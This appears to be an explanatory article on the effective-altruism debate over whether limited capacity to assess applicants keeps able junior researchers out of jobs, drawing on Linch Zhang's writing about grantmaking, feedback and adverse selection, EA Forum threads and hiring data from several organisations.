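# Linch Zhang and the debate on vetting capacity in the hiring of junior researchers

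## What it means for vetting to limit hiring

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work, and then to fund and staff that work. It includes research organisations such as Rethink Priorities, funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and a careers adviser, 80,000 Hours. Staff, donors and job-seekers use a public online discussion board, the EA Forum, to argue about how the movement is run.

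One of the movement's longest-running arguments is about jobs. Its organisations say they need more people, yet they reject most applicants, including many junior researchers, who have little or no research record in the field they want to enter. One explanation is that the organisations cannot assess enough candidates well, so able people go unhired. Linch Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities and later a grantmaker, has written about judging applicants, which is part of this wider debate.

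Nick (2026) was still making this complaint in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking why every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and why organisations with money do not create more posts for them. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. These applicants often lack the particular skills and background knowledge for the role, and organisations often lack the management capacity to absorb more staff. Neither reason involves poor assessment of applicants, so there are plausible alternatives to the vetting explanation.

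### Four kinds of shortage

The EA Forum topic page *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two organisations, each with ten staff and a wish to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has been hiring actively for a year, but has found nobody suitable, so it has a talent constraint. Organisation B has under $1 million, just enough to cover its current costs. Several talented people have written to B asking for work, but it could not afford to hire them, so it has a funding constraint. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two.

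Vetting means judging whether a candidate, project or grant application is good enough to hire or fund. The same page lists it as a scarce resource, but the example does not cover it. Suppose a third organisation, C, has A's money and B's talented applicants, but its staff cannot pick them out from three hundred applications. C leaves the post empty or hires the applicant from the most famous university. C has a vetting constraint because more capacity to assess people would lead to more or better hires, even with the same money and applicants.

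Now suppose that Organisation D has the money to hire and knows which applicants it wants, but its two senior researchers already manage as many junior staff as they can train properly, so it has no supervision capacity left. A better work test (a sample task, often timed and paid, that employers use to judge candidates) would rank the applicants more accurately, but D still could not hire them.

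From the outside, A, C and D are hard to tell apart. All three have money, have rejected many applicants, and say they need people. C may even look like A to its own managers, since someone who fails to recognise good candidates will sincerely report that there were none. Ebenezer Dukakis made a related complaint in a 2026 comment under Nick's post, saying that EA organisations seem very sure of their ways of evaluating candidates and asking how many have checked that high scores correlate with good work afterwards. An employer's own account of what it lacks is therefore weak evidence on this question.

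### The argument of 2019, which was about grants

Toon Alfrink, who had run a small AI safety education project called RAISE, set out the vetting explanation in *EA is vetting-constrained* in March 2019. Alfrink began by asking why the EA movement was not growing faster. It had billions of dollars, plenty of talented people who wanted EA work and could not get it, and, by Alfrink's estimate, at least 10 to 20 young organisations that would gladly use the money to employ those people.

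Alfrink starts from the problem that anyone who delegates work needs a way to tell whether the person taking it on can do it. Companies set hiring standards and review performance, universities rely on prestige and rough measures of quality, and markets reward whoever sells the most. Established EA organisations either hire people directly or vet other people's projects, and Alfrink examines the vetting of projects, comparing two explanations for why so few new organisations got funding. On the "high standards" hypothesis, grantmakers have looked at the newcomers and judged them not good enough, perhaps because weak projects would damage the movement's reputation. On the "vetting bottleneck" hypothesis, grantmakers are badly understaffed and cannot establish in time whether a project clears the bar, so they hold off or give to an organisation they already know.

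Alfrink thought both were probably true and offered some anecdotes for the second. One start-up reached the interview stage with a funder, was rejected, and pressed for an explanation. The funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied on the strength of references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and at one point admitted it lacked the capacity to review the application sufficiently. Alfrink added that payouts from EA Funds, a set of pooled donation funds, seemed to go mostly to safe and established recipients.

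This evidence is thin, because "we lack capacity" is also a polite way to say no, and both stories come from applicants. The payout Alfrink linked to dated from August 2018, and a commenter noted that the next two rounds had included less established projects. Alfrink's more general point is more convincing. Whatever the right standard is, it would be surprising if every established organisation made better use of an extra dollar than every new one. The post's conclusion follows from this point: if vetting is scaled up and more organisations are funded, the talented people will find jobs in them.

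In that chain, people are out of work because the organisations that would have employed them never got started, not because an employer misjudged them. The argument changes a good deal when applied to an employer choosing among candidates. A funder with unspent money can fund every good project it identifies, so an extra assessor can mean extra grants. An employer with one vacancy makes one hire however well it assesses people. Better vetting changes who gets the job but not the number of jobs, unless the employer was keeping posts empty because it doubted the applicants, or would create a post for an outstanding one.

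Employers also have an easier judgement to make than funders. A research organisation usually understands the work it is hiring for and can give applicants a piece of it as a test, whereas a funder may have to evaluate a plan in a field that none of its staff know. But the employer has more to do afterwards, because a junior researcher needs a manager and a grantee runs the project independently.

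One reader noticed that hiring and grantmaking looked different. Alfrink described funders who assessed too little and fell back on prestige, while a recent post about job-hunting described someone with a highly prestigious CV who was assessed at length and still rejected. No one in the thread gives a good explanation for why the two would differ so much. Rejection after long assessment could be a sign of poor assessment, or of many strong candidates for few places, but it does not suggest a shortage of assessment hours.

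Another reader pointed out that the two hypotheses are connected, because whether there is enough vetting depends on how high the bar is. No amount of vetting would be enough if the bar were impossibly high, and without a bar there would be no need to vet. This reader suspected that the bar was too high.

### What the grantmakers replied

Denise Melchin, funding manager of the EA Meta Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, disagreed most directly. The fund had just held its first open application round, which drew fewer applications than Melchin had expected and left time to spare for vetting. The fund supported roughly a quarter of the applications. Melchin was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar and did not investigate those further. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and investigating them confirmed that first impression. Melchin concluded that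 this area lacked mentoring and active outreach, not vetting, but noted that few people were starting projects there and that other areas differed. The situation was the same a year later, with about 12 applications in each round.

Melchin's figures are the most concrete evidence in the thread, and they count against Alfrink's position for this one fund. Their weakness is that the same person formed the first impressions and checked them, and there is no report of how the rejected projects later did.

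Claire Zabel, who had worked on EA grants at Open Philanthropy, thought it was "somewhat directionally correct", but not precise, to call vetting the bottleneck. She said funders had already picked the easy cases, so each further grant took more effort. Sometimes that effort went into vetting, because the case was confusing or nobody knew the people. Other times it went into advising an inexperienced team, steering a project towards a better goal, or finding the project in the first place. Zabel suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, though she couldn't easily say why, and wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors. A reader who had considered becoming a grantmaker doubted that funders could make use of more of them. The reply was a guess that the limit lay in managing, mentoring and vetting the grantmakers. If so, Alfrink's problem applies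 to grantmakers too.

Jan Kulveit, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, thought that both of Alfrink's hypotheses were partly right, but that the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. He thought adding staff to the funders would therefore help less than one might expect. A grantmaker who receives an ambitious proposal about AI alignment, for example, has to ask an expert. Junior experts hesitate to endorse it, and the few people with final authority are busy with other work. A commenter objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund and rely on signs such as the strength of the founding team. The objection seems fair for a simple project but less so for research, where judging the work is most of the difficulty.

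Kulveit's answer is the most useful of the three for hiring because it ties vetting to supervision. The senior researcher who can tell a promising work test from a merely polished one is often the person who would manage the candidate, so marking and mentoring take up the same person's time. An organisation can therefore be short of both at once, and moving senior staff to relieve one shortage makes the other worse.

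### From grants to junior researchers

Benjamin Todd, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, reached a similar view in a different way. 80,000 Hours had said in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that people were scarcer than money. The phrase "talent gaps" caused confusion, and three years later the organisation issued a correction, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which explained that fields lack specific skills and hardly ever lack "talent" in general. Meanwhile, forum users proposed so many other constraints that Agarwalla (2020) compiled them in *Collection of constraints in EA*, which lists networks, vetting, appetite for risk and coordination, among others.

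In a podcast that November, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd divided the movement's history into stages. At first it lacked money, and once large donors arrived it lacked people, including able junior staff. Todd thought that by 2020 the main limits were specialist skills and organisational capacity, and that a new graduate without special skills might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. Todd counted a "searching/vetting bottleneck" as part of the limit on organisational capacity, along with limits on the ability to train people, manage them and find useful work for large numbers of them. The movement had nothing that could absorb even one thousand people, whereas Teach For America, which places graduates in schools, takes in thousands a year.

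Todd stressed that this was a matter of degree, and did not estimate how much of the problem was vetting and how much was management. Arden Koehler, the interviewer, added that when too few people are available to assess grants, money flows less freely, which looks like a shortage of funds. The balance between money and people also keeps shifting. Eight months after the podcast, Todd reported in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that money was again growing faster than the number of people.

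In May 2021, Michael Aird applied the idea to junior researchers in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (MichaelA, 2021). He observed that there were many important open questions, many organisations and funders willing to pay for work on them, and many aspiring researchers, but that these were not being matched with one another. Funders and employers would take people on if they could trust them to do the work well "without requiring too much training or vetting". Some applicants would do better in another kind of job but have no good way to find that out, so they keep applying, which is a burden on them and on the people who read their applications. Others would make good researchers but never apply, or apply without success. Aird thought this might often happen because organisations cannot vet, train and manage them.

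That sentence combines a vetting constraint with a supervision constraint, and Aird did not try to measure them separately. The difference matters because hiring can fail even when vetting succeeds. In one of Aird's own cases, a junior researcher does an impressive independent project and convinces an organisation that they are probably worth hiring, but the organisation lacks the funding or managers to hire them.

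A commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, quoted Melchin, Zabel and Kulveit to argue that the 2019 replies showed EA was "not that vetting-constrained". In the commenter's view, the movement had solved its money problem and now lacked good projects and people clearly able to carry them out. The commenter added that some bottleneck will always exist and does not mean that grantmakers are making a mistake, since they will run out of either money or good projects unless the two happen to match.

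Aird answered that this left out the possibility that good projects exist but grantmakers cannot find them or tell them from worse ones. Funders often make no real estimate of a project's value because a quick look suggests it would be hard to judge. Aird accepted that Melchin's reply counted against a vetting constraint in one area. Zabel's reply broadly supported it as one important limit among several, and Kulveit's was mixed. Three weeks later, Aird added that several managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of the EA Funds, had since described strong vetting constraints in a public question session.

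Aird read the thread more accurately. Zabel and Kulveit said that vetting was not the whole bottleneck, or quite the right name for it, but neither denied that more capacity to assess would lead to better decisions. AllAmericanBreakfast asked which shortage was the largest, and the replies do favour one broader than vetting, a shortage of experienced people who can both judge a project and improve it. But all three grantmakers were talking about grants. Aird relied largely on personal observation for claims about junior researchers, and named the lack of interviews and surveys as a weakness of the series.

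## What Linch Zhang has written about judging applicants

Zhang, who posts on the EA Forum as "Linch", has chosen among applicants for both jobs and grants. In 2021 he was a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which advises funders on how to spend their money, and helped to run one of its hiring rounds. In January 2022 he also became a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds. The fund made about 250 grants worth some $10 million in 2022, in areas that include advanced AI and pandemics (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). Much of Zhang's writing about applicants concerns grants, and only some of it applies to hiring.

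### Hiring junior researchers at Rethink Priorities

In October 2021 Rethink Priorities advertised research posts at $65,000 to $85,000 a year on its longtermist team, which works on improving the long-run future. The organisation was expanding, and by November it was also launching a research programme on AI governance and strategy. Zhang recruited for the team on the EA Forum and described its drawbacks as well as its attractions. The drawbacks included remote work, the organisation's lack of interest in academic publishing, less freedom for researchers than in a university, and the absence of senior longtermist researchers on the team. Zhang later partly withdrew the point about freedom. The lack of senior staff was more serious, because vetting and supervision depend on them.

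At least three people asked Zhang for a private call to discuss whether the job would suit them. He refused because he was partly responsible for the hiring and might accidentally reveal something about the criteria, which would be unfair to candidates outside his network. Instead he answered questions in public, where every applicant could read the replies, and asked readers to tell him if they thought this was a bad policy.

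The policy has a drawback, because people ask things in private that they would not ask in public, and a half-hour conversation might show a candidate that the job is wrong for them. A colleague of Zhang's thought little was lost. The first stage of the application took two hours at most and would teach people about the job, so anyone considering a call might as well apply. This is sensible advice for one applicant, but if everyone follows it, the employer has more applications to read.

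Zhang also tried to estimate the value of a junior hire, after someone at another small research organisation asked how much good they would do by moving. He guessed that a year of a junior longtermist researcher's work might be worth as much as an extra $2.2 million for EA causes, mainly because funders would make better decisions. He called the figure very loose, and his colleague Michael Aird disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Even if the figure is roughly right, it is the value of having someone in the post, so an employer who wrongly decides that nobody is good enough loses all of it. Picking the second-best candidate by mistake loses only the difference between two people, which may be small.

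In a public question session in December 2020, Rethink Priorities staff discussed a paid internship programme that they wanted to start the next year if they could raise the money. Peter Wildeford, one of the founders, hoped it would let the organisation identify and train many more researchers, whom it could then hire or recommend to other employers. Another answer was that senior researchers were hard to find, so the best way to get them was to hire and train junior and mid-level ones. An internship gives an employer months of evidence about someone, compared with a few hours from a work test, but it also takes up a supervisor's time for those months. When people asked in 2021 whether the longtermist team would offer summer fellowships, Zhang said it probably would, depending partly on whether it had the capacity to manage them.

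Aird, who had joined a month before the 2020 session, described his own experience as an applicant. In 2019 he applied for about 30 roles and got two offers, both after a work test. Employers often rejected him on his CV, but he often did well when they let him go further. In 2020 he applied for about 11 roles and got four offers. Aird's theory was that he already had the skills in 2019 but lacked clear signs of them, such as a relevant job. His experience fits a vetting constraint at the CV stage, but it is only one case. He also spent 2020 building up his skills and knowledge, so the later employers were judging a somewhat different candidate.

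### Why grantmakers look at most applications only briefly

Zhang (2022) published *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* after four months as a grantmaker, and credited most of the ideas to more senior colleagues and advisers. Several of the lessons depend on the claim that the best grants do far more good than borderline ones, and that grantmakers can see this before paying out. Zhang quoted another grantmaker's view that the top tenth of grants does at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth.

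Grantmakers are also short of time. Everyone at the Long-Term Future Fund worked there part-time, usually on top of a demanding main job. Each hour they spend on a borderline application leaves less time to find a great project, persuade a capable person to start one, or advise the best applicants. Zhang thought that beginners, himself included, agonised too long over single grants. Clearly good applications should be funded and clearly bad ones rejected without much study. Most borderline projects are borderline because they would make little difference either way, but a few could turn out either very good or very harmful, and those deserve a close look if it can settle the matter.

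The argument is that more checking is worthwhile only if the probability that it changes the decision, multiplied by the good gained if it does, is larger than the good the evaluator could do with the same time. Suppose an hour's work has a 2% chance of reversing a decision, and the reversal would be worth $20,000. The hour is then worth $400, and a grantmaker who could do more good than that by looking for new projects should stop checking. Zhang gave no such figures, and relied on a judgement that further study rarely changes the outcome. A reader called Yitz asked whether anyone had tested this by writing down first impressions of some grants, researching them further and counting how often their view changed. The test would take little effort, but nobody in the thread offered a result.

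In the comments on *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Michael Plant asked how much grantmakers agree with each other. He suggested that if they agree about the best grants, less busy people could take over the work and spend longer on each application. Zhang replied that managers at his fund usually did agree, and that funders were already recruiting more widely. He said he would not have qualified himself two years earlier. But he expected extra staff to do more good by making more grants and advising the best grantees than by studying borderline cases. On this view, a funder can be right to assess most applications quickly even when it is badly short of evaluators. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) gave newcomers much the same advice, saying that most of the value comes from finding or creating projects far above the bar,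 and little from sorting those close to it.

The argument supports a quick first sift of job applications. It is weaker for the finalists, because an employer with one vacancy has to choose even among clearly good candidates. A researcher may also stay for years, and a work test probably reveals more about a candidate than another hour with a written proposal reveals about a project. So both p and g are likely to be larger late in a hiring round.

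Zhang's explanation of why funders reject applications applies more easily to hiring. When the fund seriously considered a project but turned it down, the reason was usually doubt about the applicant or their fit with the project. He listed poor vetting by the fund as one possible cause. Someone who submits a badly planned research project might be an excellent operations manager, but the fund's process would not reveal this. An employer testing people for a single research post would also miss such abilities.

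### Feedback to rejected applicants

Zhang recalled having been outspoken about the value of feedback for people who narrowly missed out on jobs at EA organisations, but he thought detailed feedback on grant applications was rarely worth the time, especially for rejected applicants. In his view, quick comments seldom improve a plan and can do harm, because people give too much weight to the opinion of someone with money. Helping an applicant change course takes careful attention and several calls, and even then a rejected project rarely becomes an outstanding one. This conclusion saddened him because he enjoyed giving feedback and considered it a basic sign of respect.

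Readers suggested quicker methods, such as letting the grantmaker tick a reason on a list. Buck, who had made grants for the EA Infrastructure Fund, answered that short explanations are quick to write but can make applicants very angry, and that wording them carefully enough to avoid this takes time. Vincent van der Holst, whose team had spent about 50 hours on roughly four unsuccessful proposals, pointed out that silence can be insulting too. If he had known the reasons, he might have given up or sent something better, and either would have saved the grantmakers work.

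Ariel Pontes (2024), who founded EA Romania, replied to Zhang at length in *Grantmakers should give more feedback*. Pontes accepted that long feedback may take too much work, but objected that this could not justify the practice at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which by Pontes's account gave no feedback by default and one sentence on request. Pontes argued that the movement encourages people to apply when in doubt, and that if funders then reject them without reasons, and nobody knows the odds, people come to feel that funders do not respect them, and some leave. Pontes worried most about founders of national groups, whose experience can affect a whole local movement. Pontes based this on conversations with frustrated applicants, and admitted that they might not be typical.

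One commenter objected that Pontes had estimated neither the benefits nor the downsides, but described a form of feedback that takes very little effort. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, had told this person that their proposal was not among the top rejected ones. The fund ranked proposals anyway, and the message helped the applicant decide to drop the project. Another comment gave rough success rates for 2023: the Long-Term Future Fund had financed 196 of about 911 applications, and the Infrastructure Fund 121 of about 492. These figures corrected a prospective applicant's guess that the rates were ten times lower, without anyone having to write personal letters.

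A third commenter agreed with Pontes about the harm but thought compulsory feedback would worsen the shortage of vetting, because the same few trusted people would have to write it. Zhang also linked feedback to capacity. In August 2023, in the comments on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), he said he would love to give more feedback if the fund had about three times its capacity. Until then, he put other things first, including faster decisions and more reviewers for each application. Wanting more reviewers is in some tension with his view in 2022 that closer study rarely changes a decision.

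The case for feedback is stronger in hiring, at least for candidates who reach the last stages. The employer has already marked their tests and interviewed them, and they will probably apply for similar jobs elsewhere, where the advice is still useful. Someone who ran a hiring round for contractors at the Centre for Effective Altruism felt that giving feedback was little extra work after the interviews, and found that it helped some rejected candidates find other work. Low (2024) discussed hiring managers together with grantmakers in *Making it easier for decision makers to give feedback*, and broadly agreed with Zhang about the downsides of giving feedback.

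Early rejections are harder to explain usefully. According to *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, a competitive process usually leaves too little time to evaluate everyone fairly, so evaluators look for some people who are safe and good enough. Most of the others just don't stand out, and an honest letter to them would contain little they could act on.

### What an earlier rejection reveals

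Zhang's 2023 post warned new donors about adverse selection. Projects still looking for money tend to be worse than average because other funders have already taken many of the good ones. Suppose 100 projects apply to an established fund and 20 of them are good. If the fund pays for 15 of the good ones and 10 of the others, 75 projects remain, of which 5 are good. The chance that a project a new donor meets is good has then fallen from 20% to about 7%.

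Donors often cannot see the information a fund used to judge an applicant. In one of Zhang's anonymised cases, an academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was standard. In another, the applicant had already spent one research grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. Funders keep such reasons to themselves because some of the information is confidential, writing it up takes time, and others might copy a subjective verdict. Zhang also included a case where caution was a mistake. He had worries about an applicant's history, but another funder supported the applicant, and as far as he could tell the problems he feared did not occur.

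Niki Kotsenko, a commenter, observed that a rejection is a strong warning if funders mostly reject bad applicants, but no warning at all if they run out of money. Hiring is usually closer to the second case. If 300 people apply for one post and 30 of them could do it well, 29 of the 299 rejected applicants are still able, almost the same proportion as in the full pool. The next employer therefore learns very little from a single rejection. A long run of rejections looks worse, but employers who all sift by the same credentials will all make the same mistake. Aird's 2019 applications would have looked like a warning to anyone who counted them.

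Zhang thought that funders should share some of what they know with each other. He would pass on concerns about an applicant's character, judgements of work the other funder cannot see, and expert opinion from outside the other funder's field. He would not pass on the mere fact that a proposal fell below the bar, or an opinion of published work the other funder can read. A commenter called Yellow objected that private channels have many of the same faults as public criticism, and that funders should usually either speak openly or drop the matter.

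Work tests are normally private, so if employers adopted Zhang's rule, it would seem to let them tell each other how a candidate had done, though Zhang did not propose this. Sharing results could save assessors' time and help a strong candidate who came second, much as Rethink Priorities hoped to recommend its interns to other organisations. It could also spread one assessor's mistake to every employer who asked.

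## Whether weak assessment keeps able researchers out of jobs

Alfrink made the vetting argument about grants, and Aird extended it to junior researchers without separating assessment from supervision. The argument can explain why able people go unhired only if five claims are true. These claims are a reconstruction of the debate, not Zhang's own text.

1. More able junior candidates apply than employers hire.
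2. Employers have the money and the work to take on more of them.
3. Cheap signals such as CVs do not pick them out.
4. Reliable assessment uses scarce senior time.
5. More assessment would lead to more hires, or to better ones.

### An invented hiring round

Suppose 400 people apply to a research organisation and 20 of them could do the job well. Someone spends 10 minutes screening each application, which takes about 67 hours. The screen passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the rest, leaving 54 people, 16 of them suitable. A senior researcher then reviews each of the 54 for two hours, which takes 108 hours. The whole round takes about 175 staff hours, and the initial screen rejects four suitable applicants.

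If the two-hour review also never makes a mistake, giving it to all 400 applicants without a screen would find the missing four. It would take 800 hours, which is 625 more than before, or about 156 for each extra person found. An employer with room for all 20 might happily spend that time, particularly if it believed Zhang's rough guess that a junior researcher's year is worth $2.2 million.

But if the organisation can supervise only two new people, it hires two either way, so finding the other four helps only if one of them is better than the best two of the sixteen. The review of the 54 is still well worth doing, because 70% of that group are unsuitable.

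### Able applicants and empty posts

The best evidence that employers turn away able people comes from Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, wrote that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. Open Philanthropy put applicants through three work tests and an interview, gave 12 people a three-month trial, and hired five people in all. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the applicants it could not hire had the potential to excel there.

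Other rounds were just as selective, though it is harder to tell how good the applicants were. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) received 66 applications for two posts in 2018 and made two offers. According to *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, the median candidate was a worse fit than the staff had expected, while the best candidates were a better fit. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, reports in its *Hiring retrospective* that about 145 applications for a research job led to 24 work tests, five work trials and one hire.

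The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events and supports local groups, published figures for 12 roles it had advertised between January 2021 and April 2022. They drew an average of 54 applications each. CEA hired about 1.9% of applicants for the seven roles it was actively trying to fill. It had first reported 2.4%, but corrected the figure after a commenter noticed that the calculation left out a role with no hire.

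The number of applicants is weak evidence of their ability, however. CEA had 52 applicants for one product manager job and 113 for a similar one six months later, because the second advert reached job boards outside the movement. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) described applying for about 25 roles since January, each with hundreds of applicants and one with over 1,200. A reply raised the same problem, guessing that at least 800 of the 1,200 were hopeless or automated. Ball answered that plenty of good people remained without them, which seems right given what Open Philanthropy found.

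It is more doubtful that there are jobs for these people. Open Philanthropy had money, but much of the work it had in mind was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show people and too little training material. Muehlhauser described its ability to "assess and deploy" generalist researchers as weak, and thought it needed more clearly defined work and better training before it could take on most of its applicants, even among the strongest.

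A commenter under Ball's post who hires researchers reported knowing of tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to employ, but said it was much harder to find someone who could develop and carry out a research strategy unsupervised. Although this is only one employer's account, it is the clearest testimony against the vetting explanation for junior posts, because the employer had already identified able people and still was not hiring them. The same commenter cited a survey in which leaders of EA organisations ranked leadership and people management among their highest priorities and generalist research skills among their lowest.

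Lauren, from the job service Animal Advocacy Careers, offered evidence that some posts stay empty. The service published 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers reposted 18% of the high-impact jobs, against 2.5% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because needing a scarce skill was one of the service's criteria for a high-impact job. Lauren also agreed with Ball that the animal movement has too few high-impact roles to employ all its talented people.

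### What CVs and tests reveal about a candidate

CEA tried to find out whether it could screen applications automatically. In *Predictors of success in hiring CEA’s Full-Stack Engineer*, AK. and Ben_West (2022) recorded years of experience, highest degree, senior or managerial job titles, typing errors and any past job at a very large technology company from the CVs of 85 applicants. None of these had a statistically significant link with getting through a stage of the round. A commenter noted that the sample was small, with only seven people in the technology company group. The outcome studied was also CEA's own decisions rather than job performance, and the role was an engineering one. Zhang commented that he would be interested in data from CEA's hiring overall, though he noted that different roles need different skills.

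EAF's figures bear more directly on hiring researchers. Applicants for its research post first submitted a CV and a long application form and took a test of general mental ability. Their combined score on these had almost no correlation (−0.06) with their later score on the research work test, whereas for the operations post the correlation was 0.57. But very few people took the research work test, and all of them had done well in the first stage, which by itself weakens a correlation.

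That effect, called range restriction, also led to a large revision in research on hiring. Researchers measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. If an employer hires only high scorers, scores vary little among its staff, and the correlation is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier summaries had adjusted far too much. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom their employers had not chosen by the method in question, so the correlations usually needed little adjustment.

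Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set their new estimates beside those in an influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter:

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
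| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Newer data have lowered the figure for mental ability to 0.23. EAF had included a mental ability test because an update of the 1998 summary ranked such tests as the best predictor, so the lower figure weakens EAF's reason for using one.

Suppose an employer hires the top scorer out of 50 applicants, and scores and performance both follow a normal distribution. With a perfect test, the new employee would on average be 2.25 standard deviations better than the typical applicant. With a structured interview they would be about 0.94 better, with a work sample 0.74, with an unstructured interview 0.43, and with years of experience 0.16. The choice of method matters, but even a structured interview gives less than half the gain of a perfect test. Combining methods helps somewhat. Sackett and colleagues found an average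 validity of 0.47 across five common methods and every possible combination of them.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. In about a tenth of settings, a structured interview's validity is probably below 0.18, which makes it no better than an average unstructured one. Work samples and job knowledge tests generally don't suit junior research jobs that people learn after they start. Sackett and colleagues also could not tell whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced candidates, so an employer that wants to hire for promise has less reliable information than the table suggests.

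Some EA employers disagree with the research on interviews. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025), by a hiring manager with over ten years' experience, defended unstructured interviews because they let the interviewer pursue an unexpected strength or weakness. One person replied that structured interviews are boring to run, but that the most successful people they had hired nearly always came from a well-designed process. Several people favoured planned questions with room for follow-ups. Most structured interviews already allow follow-ups, so the practical disagreement is small.

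### The cost of looking harder

EAF's staff spent about 400 hours on the 2018 round, or 200 for each offer. They expected the next round to take about 250 hours, because they had already designed the process. Abraham Rowe, who had helped run several dozen rounds for about 15 organisations, wrote for Good Structures in November 2025 that he typically spent 50 to 60 hours hiring someone he would manage. He guessed that the other people involved spent about the same amount of time in total.

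Some of this time comes from senior staff. At EAF, the candidate's potential supervisor marked the work tests. But organisations often let junior staff help choose candidates, according to Rowe, and much of the work is handling email and reading unsuccessful applications. The time spent on hiring also looks smaller when compared with the time spent on management afterwards. A manager who gives a new researcher three hours a week spends about 150 hours on them in the first year, more than Rowe's estimate for the whole search.

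Muehlhauser's experience better supports the claim that good assessment takes a lot of time and supervision. In most cases Open Philanthropy could not tell who suited the work until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that it could get this below four to six weeks. The organisation has to supervise candidates during that time, so assessing people takes up supervisors' time, as employing them does.

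In a survey raised in the discussion of Ball's post, leaders of EA organisations valued their first choice for a junior post at a median of $50,000 more than their second, and for a senior post at $225,000 more. Another hundred hours of assessment is cheap by comparison. Ball distrusted the figures because only seven people had answered. Another commenter, Jason, thought the respondents knew what their first choice had gone on to do, while the runner-up was abstract to them. He also doubted that a hiring round is as reliable as the SAT, the American university admissions test, which itself cannot pick out the single best student from a large group of good ones. If running a round five times would produce three or four different winners, the winner is probably not far ahead of the runner-up.

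Jason's objection counts against the dollar figures, but it doesn't show that employers are choosing well. A noisy process can reject the best applicant early, and employers rarely find out because they see only the people they hired. Rowe had seldom seen an organisation check how its rejected candidates did later, or whether its scores had predicted performance. The hiring manager who defended unstructured interviews thought employers could learn a fair amount from where rejected applicants ended up. Another suggestion was to advance a few rejected applicants at random to the next stage and see how they did, which would be a cheap and direct test of the screen. Rowe's impression is that most organisations don't run such experiments.

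### High bars, low pay and insiders

Many applicants and few hires could also have other explanations, such as very high hiring standards. EAF's rule was to hire no one unless it found a great candidate, because a weaker one would take up too much management time. Lauren similarly thought that a bad hire could cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. Ball replied that many people can do an ordinary communications or fundraising job well enough, and asked whether anyone had compared the length of a search with the quality of the work that followed, which nobody in the thread had done. For junior researchers, high standards are hard to separate from poor assessment, because an employer that doubts its tests has good reason to require a higher score.

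Low pay may explain some empty posts in animal welfare. A commenter from the charity evaluator ACE wrote that animal charities can't offer competitive salaries, and that she first had to raise the money to keep her current staff. The evidence that low pay leaves posts empty is weaker elsewhere. Everyone CEA offered one of its main roles accepted, whereas only about half of the offers to product managers in a comparison group of technology companies led to a hire. Fewer than 1% of Open Philanthropy's applicants explicitly withdrew during its very demanding process. Pay could still deter people from applying, which these figures wouldn't show.

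The third possibility is that employers prefer people they already know. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none came through cold outreach. The organisation marked the tests blind, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely at that stage, but Muehlhauser admitted that one test may have unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas. If so, the test gave insiders an unfair advantage, and a better one would help outsiders.

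AK. and Ben_West (2022), in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?*, looked at 492 applicants for eight roles at CEA. Those who had attended a main effective altruism conference or read a book about the movement were somewhat more likely to advance, but the link was noisy, and they advised hiring managers against relying on it heavily. The complaint may be fairer for senior jobs. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* attributes the shortage of managers to organisations wanting people who already belong to the movement. That shortage also limits the number of juniors.

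Visas are another obstacle. About 30% of Open Philanthropy's 58 best performers needed one to work in the United States, and in 2018 the organization found them fairly hard to get.

### What employers could do about it

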